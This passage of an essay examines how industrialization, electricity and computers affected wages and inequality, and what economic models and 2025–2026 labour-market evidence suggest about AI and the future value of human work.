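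Disasters do not reliably reduce inequality. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* reports both effects. Scheidel accepts that most wars before modern times moved wealth from losers to winners, which is why he singles out wars of mass mobilisation as reducing inequality. The effects of epidemics have also varied. The plague of 1630 killed perhaps a third of the people of northern Italy, but Alfani found that it did not reduce inequality as the Black Death had. One reason he gives is that rich families had by then adopted inheritance rules that kept their estates together.

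Inequality has sometimes fallen without a disaster, as in much of Latin America in the 2000s, but there it started very high and did not fall enough to refute Scheidel. His claim is about how high inequality comes down, so the towns and villages that stayed fairly equal for centuries do not refute it either. They do suggest that preventing great concentrations of wealth may be easier than breaking them up.

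Most people also gain little when collapse reduces inequality. If mean income falls from four times subsistence to twice, the highest sustainable Gini drops from 0.75 to 0.5 because there is less to take, and the poor may gain nothing. The Black Death did make surviving workers richer, but only because landlords needed them. If machines could do nearly all the work, an equally deadly epidemic would not leave owners short of labour.

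## Who gained from industry, electricity and computers

Farming societies rarely produced much more than their members needed to survive, which limited what anyone could gain from a better plough. Industry removed that limit, and income per person in Britain is now more than ten times what it was in 1800. The people dividing this growing income had much the same motives and abilities as their ancestors. British workers gained little from the early factories for two generations. Workers in rich countries then did very well in the age of electricity but have fared unevenly since computers spread.

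### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen called the decades in which British output grew but wages hardly did "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described these conditions in 1844 in a book on the English working class. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a wage can buy, rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, and recovered by 1900.

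The low wage figure is based on Charles Feinstein's work. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998) allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and concluded that a typical working-class family's standard of living was less than 15 per cent higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

Other historians think workers did better. Gregory Clark built a different consumer price index and found much faster growth in real wages, though Allen (2007), in *Pessimism preserved*, argued that many of Clark's changes made the index worse. Most estimates start from daily wages, but nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and found that the usual method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*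 (Crafts, 2020) compares the competing estimates and corrects Allen's figures to 39 per cent for output per worker and 18 per cent for wages.

| Estimate of real wage growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Feinstein's wages and prices | 12 |
| Feinstein's wages, Allen's prices | 18 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Clark | 46.5 |

If Clark is right, wages rose slightly faster than output per worker and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Allen and Crafts prefer the lower wage figures, but they disagree about who received the difference. Workers spent their wages largely on food and rent, while employers sold cloth and other manufactures, whose prices were falling fast. A weaver's wage could therefore equal the value of more and more cloth without buying much more bread. Labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of output, so Crafts divided wages by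 the price of everything Britain produced, using data Allen did not have in 2009. He found that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 per cent. Profits took a much larger share of income than before, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8 per cent in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860. Crafts therefore warns economists against treating the episode as a precedent for AI.

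Even on his own figures, average earnings in 1830 bought only about 14 per cent more than in 1770. One reason is that the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, at least twice as fast as the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that the population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year without lowering wages before 1760, and by 1.5 per cent afterwards. Machinery may have saved British workers from a severe fall in wages while doing little to raise their pay, which fits Russell's remark that the extra output of the industrial age went first into supporting a larger population.

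Wages also don't measure living conditions. According to a table in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, life expectancy at birth in the 1860s was 33 years in large towns, almost the same as fifty years earlier, compared with 46.5 years in the countryside.

### The handloom weavers

Some workers lost far more than the averages suggest. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s but 300 by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). All this cheap yarn had to be woven, and families still wove by hand at home. Between about 1780 and 1800, weavers are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Thousands of people took up the trade, including many spinners who had lost their work to machines.

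Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that this golden age helped cause its own end. Because weavers were expensive, even a crude power loom could pay for itself, so inventors and manufacturers had a reason to develop one sooner. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

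Handloom weavers stayed in the trade even as their pay collapsed. Britain had about 240,000 of them in 1820 and roughly as many in the early 1830s, partly because they hated factory discipline and partly because they had few alternatives. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. The number of handloom weavers had fallen to 43,000 by 1850. Someone counting jobs would therefore have missed the harm from the power loom for about twenty years.

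In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main work withdrawing that opinion. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty at the time. Nobody has found a passage in which he says so. He wrote in a letter of 1821 that "there would be no demand for labor" if machinery could do all the work that people did.

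### What ended the pause

Allen's explanation for why wages lagged and then rose is based on the supply of capital and does not require any change in politics. The new inventions needed mills, docks, machines and houses for growing towns, so they raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate climbed from about 10 per cent to over 20. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing, so investment rose as profits grew, from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with output. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the lag in wages nearly vanished, because there were no extra workers to house and equip.

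This account depends on how easily capital can take the place of labour. Economists measure that by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is near zero when every machine needs a worker and large when machines can do without one. Allen's own equations are more flexible, but a simple version shows the logic. If *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, adjusted for its productivity, then

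labour's income ÷ capital's income is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1/σ − 1).

Allen put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, labour's income relative to capital's rises with the fourth power of capital per unit of labour, so 10 per cent more capital per unit of labour raises the ratio by 46 per cent. If σ were 2, the exponent would be −0.5 and the same investment would lower the ratio by about 5 per cent. Wages could still rise in that case, but profits would rise faster. British capitalists' investment ended up enriching their workers because the machines were of little use without people to run them.

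Acemoglu and Johnson give two other conditions for shared gains. First, technology must create new tasks for people as well as take old ones away. Railways began to do this in the 1830s, and after about 1850 manufacturers also hired growing numbers of people to design, repair and maintain things and to keep the books. Second, workers must have enough power to claim a share. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote. The law also hampered unions, while employers in the same district agreed not to hire each other's runaways.

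The law of master and servant, which made it a crime for a worker to break his contract, provides direct evidence that power mattered. Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, count more than 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty larceny. Most were against people who had left a job early, and employers used the law more when workers were scarce and would otherwise have got a raise. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose faster in counties where prosecutions had been common. Some miners had asked for long contracts as insurance against slumps, so coercion does not explain everything in these contracts. But the unions campaigned against the penalties, and the wage data suggest that their members stood to gain from abolition.

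The order of events favours Allen's account of the turning point. Real wages were growing steadily by the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. The Trade Union Act of 1871 began to remove the legal obstacles to unions and strikes, and an act of 1875 protected them from prosecution for criminal conspiracy (Smith, 2015, *Labour under the law*). Laws limiting factory work by children and women came earlier, in 1833 and 1847, but they dealt with hours and conditions more than pay. Politics could explain more of what came later. From 1860 to 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.03 per cent, so workers were catching up. Cheap American grain also helped them, though Allen considers it secondary.

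### Electricity and the mid-century fall in inequality

Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about 80 per cent by 1929. A steam engine had driven every machine in a building through shafts and belts, so managers had to place machines where the shafts ran. With a motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Henry Ford's engineers did so from 1913 with the moving assembly line, which cut the labour needed to assemble a Model T chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about one and a half.

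Assembly-line work was so monotonous that Ford had to replace the equivalent of his entire workforce more than three times in 1913. To keep workers, the next January he roughly doubled pay, to five dollars a day for those who qualified. Such a fast line also lost a lot of production when even a few workers stopped. Workers used this to their advantage in the winter of 1936–37, when they occupied a handful of General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and forced the largest manufacturer in the world to recognise their union.

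Inequality then fell sharply and quickly. The economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez (2003) used tax records to show that the top tenth of Americans received about 45 per cent of income in the late 1920s and the 1930s. During the Second World War their share fell to about a third within four years, and it stayed there until the 1970s. Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo (1992) found that wage gaps also narrowed in the 1940s, and called this the "Great Compression". Inequality fell similarly in most other rich countries.

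Ordinary pay could rise so much partly because new kinds of work appeared. David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940, and that between 1940 and 1980 many of the new jobs were middle-paid factory and office jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) estimated that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. They inferred both figures from changes in labour's share within each industry, so the match may be less exact than it looks.

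Schooling also affected who gained. The share of American eighteen-year-olds who had finished high school rose from about 9 per cent in 1910 to about half in 1940. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), argue that industrial employers wanted more people who could read a manual or a blueprint, but schools produced them faster than demand grew, so the extra pay for educated workers fell.

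The change took only four years, which is too fast for schooling or machinery to explain. During the war the US government controlled wages, allowed the lowest-paid workers the largest increases, and raised the top rate of income tax to 94 per cent. That supports Scheidel's view that wars of mass mobilisation greatly reduce inequality, but wartime measures cannot explain why incomes stayed so much closer together for thirty years after the controls ended. Union membership had grown from about a tenth of American workers in the early 1930s to about a third after the war. Using old opinion polls, Henry Farber and colleagues (2021) found that union households earned 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union households, and that unions in those decades drew in many workers with little education. Sweden and Switzerland both stayed neutral, but the share of income going to the richest 1 per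 cent fell steeply in Sweden, and kept falling until about 1980, while it changed little in Switzerland. Strong unions and high taxes therefore seem the more probable cause of Sweden's fall than war.

### Computers since 1980

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) pointed out that a computer can carry out a task if someone can write down the rules for it, as with bookkeeping, filing or repeating a movement on an assembly line. Many such jobs had paid middling wages to people without degrees. Since 1980 the pay of American graduates has pulled far ahead of everyone else's, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that many less educated workers earn less in real terms than their counterparts did then. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compared some 500 groups of workers, defined by age, sex, education and origin, and attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure from 1980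 to 2016 to the automation of tasks that each group used to perform.

Economists disagree about how much computers contributed to wage inequality. Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who did not, and many took this as evidence that computers had raised the value of skill. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar premium for German workers who used a pencil, which suggests that computer users may have earned more because well-paid people tend to work at desks. David Card and DiNardo (2002) added that American wage inequality rose most in the early 1980s, before most offices had computers, and slowed in the 1990s, when computers spread fastest. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, and inflation cut its value by nearly a third. French firms bought computers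 too, but France kept a high minimum wage, and the gap between its high and low earners did not widen in the same way.

Wage gaps have also narrowed more recently. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that American employers were short of staff after the pandemic and raised the lowest wages quickly enough to undo about a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980.

Labour's share of income has been harder to measure. Official figures for American business show it falling from around 64 per cent for most of the post-war period to around 58 per cent in the early 2010s. But Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) traced about a third of the decline to the way statisticians divide the earnings of the self-employed between work and capital. Dongya Koh and colleagues (2020) found that almost all of the decline disappears if software and research are not counted as investment.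 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labour's share of corporate income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the mid-1970s, and attributed half of the fall to cheaper equipment. Cheaper equipment can lower labour's share only if σ is above 1, and many other estimates for modern economies put it below 1. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) found no general decline in Europe after removing housing from the data.

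Economists also disagree about how much the income share of the rich has grown. Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the top 1 per cent of Americans received nearly 20 per cent of pre-tax income in the 2010s, about double their share in 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024) found a much smaller rise, and almost none since the 1960s after taxes and benefits, mainly because they made different assumptions about who receives unreported income. It is well established that wage inequality among American workers has risen, but not that there has been a large worldwide transfer of income from labour to capital.

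### Consumers and poorer countries

Income shares can understate how widely useful inventions were. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) compared how much productivity gains lowered prices with how much they raised profits in American business from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations as profit above the normal return on capital. Customers got most of the benefit as competitors copied the innovations and patents expired. Innovators could still make enormous fortunes, because 2 per cent of the value of something used by hundreds of millions of people is a great deal of money.

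The estimate is an average over an economy with many competing firms, and it does not show that the other 98 per cent went to the poor. Some went to rich customers, and some may have gone to landlords in the towns where the new industries settled. More importantly, lower prices only help people who have an income. The handloom weavers could buy cheaper cotton shirts than their parents could, but clothing was a small part of their spending.

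The gains also reached countries at very different times. Lant Pritchett (1997) estimated that average income in the richest country was about nine times that in the poorest in 1870 and about 45 times in 1990. Industrialization elsewhere also harmed some places. Paul Bairoch roughly estimated that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 2 per cent in 1900. By then, British mills had taken much of the market from Indian spinners and weavers, and the colonial government had little wish to protect them.

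Since about 1980 the gap has partly closed, mainly because China and later India grew. Branko Milanovic estimates that the Gini coefficient for all the world's people fell from about 0.7 near the end of the twentieth century to about 0.6 in 2018. Much of Africa did not catch up. Like Japan and South Korea before it, China began its rise by selling goods made by workers who cost far less than Europeans or Americans. Robots that cost even less would prevent other countries from starting to grow in the same way.

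### Does the record apply to AI?

The most hopeful reading of these two centuries is that the gains eventually spread. Almost everyone in the industrial countries now lives better than a prosperous weaver of 1800, and predictions that machines would make workers permanently poorer have so far been wrong. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from a think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of technology, complains that opponents of AI rely on a story of stagnant wages that is contested at best. That is fair as far as the wage data go, but gains can come too late for the workers living through the change. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who accept that wages caught up with productivity but add that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime. A weaver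 who was twenty in 1806 was in his fifties when wages in general began to rise, and his trade had nearly disappeared by then.

Acemoglu and Johnson favour the view that gains spread only when workers can bargain for them. The effect of the 1875 repeal, the American unions, and the contrast between western Europe and the lands of serfdom after the Black Death all support this view. They also stress that people choose which machines to build, so firms could design AI to give workers better information instead of replacing them. The bargaining view does not hold universally, because British wages began to rise before most workers had much power. If gains do depend on bargaining, AI could make them harder for workers to win. Workers at Flint could bargain because General Motors lost money every hour of their sit-down strike. A strike by people whom machines could replace the same afternoon would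 cost the owner very little, and the low wages of the handloom weavers show how little protest achieves when the work can be done elsewhere. Workers would need some other source of power, such as votes.

Finally, the historical record may not apply to full automation, because in every episode human labour was still needed for something. Mechanical spinning made work for weavers, the assembly line needed people beside it, and clerks displaced by computers could do work that computers could not. In Allen's model, investment raised wages because capital could not easily replace labour (σ was low). Full automation would mean that capital could easily replace labour in nearly all work (σ would be very high). Two hundred years of evidence about machines that do some tasks cannot settle what would happen if they did almost all of them, the case Ricardo described in his letter.

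Demand for working horses grew through seventy years of steam power, then fell once engines became small enough for carts and ploughs. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses in America grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, because people still needed horses to carry goods and passengers to the station. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that demand for human labour might fall in the same way.

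Even if machines become better than people at every task, people will still have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead is smallest, and it will make economic sense to leave those tasks to them. But the wage may be too low to live on, as it was for horses. Gregory Clark observes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the feed. Similarly, if hiring a machine to do an hour of a clerk's work costs 50 cents, an employer who cares only about cost will pay the clerk no more than that. She will be able to live on that wage only if machines have also made food and housing extremely cheap, but housing needs land, which machines do not make.

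Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and threaten those who refuse to support them. When horses' labour lost its value, they had no other income, and their owners decided how many to breed and how many to send to the slaughterhouse. Many people own a house, some savings or a claim on a pension fund, and in democracies they can vote to tax whoever owns the machines. A person whose wage falls to nothing can therefore still be rich. But most people own too little for property to protect them much. The poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so if their wages disappeared they would depend almost entirely on their votes.

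## Human work keeps its value

Most people would not need to rely on property or votes if they could keep earning wages. Several writers think they could, even if AI changed the economy as much as steam or electricity did.

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak call their version of this future "Futurama". AI systems do many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and do some better than any person, but people still use them as tools and feel no more inferior to them than to a fast car. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) describes a similar future called "Enduring Complementarity", in which AI stays "jagged", excellent at some things and poor at others, so it helps workers more than it replaces them. People move into management and jobs that involve dealing with other people. Workers lose some bargaining power to the owners of capital,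 but most are fine.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label does not mean that AI will matter little. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why they expect slow change even if AI's abilities keep growing fast: companies have to build products, staff have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Closing the gaps in AI's abilities would end the future Borretti describes, but Narayanan and Kapoor's could continue, at least for a time. They do not claim to know what would come afterwards.

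### How automation can raise pay

Economists usually analyse automation by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose that work. Output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. The tasks that machines still cannot do may then become more valuable, because producing more output requires them.

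Suppose 100 clerks prepare contracts. One clerk needs nine days to draft a contract and one day to check it, so together they finish ten a day. If a contract sells for $1,000, each clerk earns $100 a day. Then a program becomes able to draft contracts for $20 each. The clerks now only check contracts, so they can finish 100 a day. The larger supply lowers the price, say, to $300. After paying for the program, each clerk earns $280 a day, nearly three times the earlier amount.

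This result depends on demand growing. If customers wanted only 15 contracts a day however cheap they were, 15 clerks could check them all and the other 85 would need other work. When demand grows, checkers can be paid very well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) allows that the pay of people who verify AI's work could rise as they become scarce.

If a second program learns to check contracts for $30 each, a clerk's pay for a day's checking falls from $280 to $30, because no customer will pay her more than that, even though she works as well as before. Competition also brings the price of a contract down to $50. If she bought only contracts, she would still be better off than at the start, because a day's pay would buy six-tenths of a contract instead of a tenth. But if she spends most of her money on rent, and rents have not fallen, she is worse off, because her pay is 70 per cent lower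 than at the start.

### A limit on wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, which is how the paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that if people and machines do no more of it, either the economy cannot keep growing or the work's value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and literature, is "supplementary", because the economy can grow without more of it. If only people did a bottleneck job, the amount of it would stay fixed while machines produced ever more of everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth automating. Restrepo concludes that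 machines will eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do it alongside them. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because when two partners trade two goods, a partner with vast resources can produce both and set their relative price.

A worker's wage then settles at

*W* = *A* × *c*,

where *c* is the computing power it would take to replace her and *A* is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. If she can do several tasks, she does best to specialise in the one that would take the most computing power. People in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn even less than this formula gives, since otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

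Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses. But they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks. If *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers and *Q* is the amount that machines have, labour's share can be at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as their brain does, the world's computing power would have to grow 80,000 to 8 million times to match 8 billion people and bring labour's maximum share down to half. Doubling every year, it would take about 16 to 23 years to grow that much. Most jobs probably need much less computing than a whole brain performs, in which case it would happen sooner.

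Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if they need land or other scarce resources that the AI economy also wants. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they produce. The argument also applies only to workers' total earnings, so some workers could lose heavily while others gained.

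How suddenly workers lost pay would depend on what limited automation. If computing power were scarce, firms would automate each task gradually, and workers would have time to move to other work. If firms had plenty of computing power but lacked a method for automating the last jobs, workers in those jobs would earn a large premium until someone found one, and then their pay could drop overnight.

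### Tasks that machines might not take over

Restrepo's conclusion depends on AI being able to do everything and on computing becoming abundant. Human work could keep more of its value if either assumption were wrong.

Unreliability may be one obstacle to replacing workers with AI. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) reproduces an argument that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, and AI is harder to trust than conventional software because it does not follow fixed rules. This describes many present systems well, but engineers may be able to make them more reliable.

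Cost could also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than AI for decades at many visual tasks it can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

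Their example of a task that might need vastly more computing has become much less convincing. In 2025 the best AI score on a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 was 16 per cent, while people averaged 62 per cent. On the next version, which people can solve completely, the best AI score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

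Physical work may last longer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people do without effort, such as walking and grasping, often take far more computing than mathematics or logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations and finds that people could keep doing essential physical jobs, and earning a share of national income from them, for a long time. They would keep these jobs forever only if no amount of computing could automate them or if computing stopped growing. The first condition is hard to believe, since a human brain controls a body on about 20 watts. In the meantime, people who had lost office jobs would compete for physical work such as plumbing.

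Customers might also insist on human service. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value because humans struggle and achieve something. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are very strong. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so about sport. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch humans play.

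The concern with rank that Solnick and Hemenway measured could strengthen this demand, since human waiters and musicians would be scarce when everything else was cheap. If people spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from other people, the providers would receive a fifth of national income, however large it grew, because no machine could undercut them. That is about a third of the share labour receives now. It would be divided very unevenly if it went mainly to stars, since one singer can entertain millions. And if a few owners had most of the money to spend, most workers would earn their living by pleasing those owners.

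### Reserving work for people by law

People could also decide to keep machines out of some jobs, or stop improving them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that societies can use laws and norms to keep humans accountable for what AI does, even if the technical reasons for doing so disappear. They compare the software engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But one crane operator moves as much as a large gang of dockers once did, so requiring a human in control would not keep many people in work.

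A law can save more jobs by requiring that people do the work. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which keeps attendants employed at every filling station. Few drivers leave the state to fill up, so the ban costs local businesses little. A country that made its factories or software companies employ people instead of machines would lose customers to countries that didn't. Such laws would therefore work best for local services like teaching or care, and voters would have to keep accepting higher prices. Oregon had a similar ban but dropped most of it in 2023.

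Stopping AI development would protect every occupation at once. One of Borretti's possible futures is an international agreement to stop superintelligence, named "Butlerian Jihad" after the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The main difficulty is the incentive to cheat. Suppose each of two rival countries would most like to have the technology alone, would next prefer that neither had it, and would least like the other to have it alone. Each then does better by continuing development, whatever the other does, so both continue, although both would prefer that neither did. An agreement can change this only if each side can detect and punish cheating. Stopping all AI that could replace workers would be harder than stopping superintelligence, because much less capable systems might be enough for full automation.

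Countries have sometimes given up useful technologies. Aaronson and Barak mention nuclear power, which many people think fell short of its potential more for social and political reasons than technical ones. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but it had other ways to generate electricity. Most governments also forbid creating genetically edited children, and a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first ones in 2018. Few people stood to gain much money or power from his experiment. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the world's largest programme. AI offers both profit and military strength, the two motives that made Haldane doubt that anyone would stop research.

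Leaders of AI companies themselves began to ask for restraint in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch* (2026). Competition had already weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In February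 the company dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions* (2026).

Governments have not imposed a slower pace. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). Instead, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI, although a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive law a week later. These measures and proposals mainly concern safety. A slower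 pace would give workers more time to adjust, but only a permanent limit would keep machines out of their jobs for good.

### Employment and productivity in 2025 and 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations with the most tasks that AI could do.

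Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest, which leaves employment in the exposed group 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

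It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that it began to open before ChatGPT, and that it is smaller in national surveys. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. The Economic Policy Institute points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. But remote work does not readily explain why the losses are greatest where AI does tasks in place of people, or why the gap kept widening into 2026. AI is probably part of the cause, though nobody knows how large a part.

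Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early and it is very good at their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased code output eightfold but software releases by only 30 per cent. They explain that AI has mainly sped up writing the code, while developers still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. They also cite research by Federal Reserve economists showing that the number of software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

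The pattern in other work is similar. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the greatest gains among the least experienced. Gains for individual workers do not always affect company profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent, although more large firms were using AI agents widely. Job cuts can also make AI's effects seem larger than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 per cent because of AI they were already using.

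AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on employment. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Its estimate rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026, and earlier tables). Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, but the result makes the prediction look doubtful.

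### Why current jobs cannot settle the long run

In the contract example, the clerks earned the most just before the second program arrived. An economist who surveyed them then would have found full employment and high pay, and might have concluded that automation was good for clerks. Similarly, healthy employment in 2026 is to be expected whether human work lasts or machines later take over the remaining steps. The fall in junior hiring does not settle the question either, because employers might create new kinds of entry-level work, as they did after earlier inventions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls any findings from current data weak signals about the future.

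Earlier inventions are no better a guide, because they always left people other work to move to. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what people would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

Better evidence would come from occupations where AI could already decide what to do and check the result as well as a person can. If employers still paid people well to decide and check, something more lasting than a gap in AI's abilities would be protecting human work. Software engineering may provide this test sooner than most other professions, because few regulations stop employers from automating it.

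## A small group owns most of what produces income

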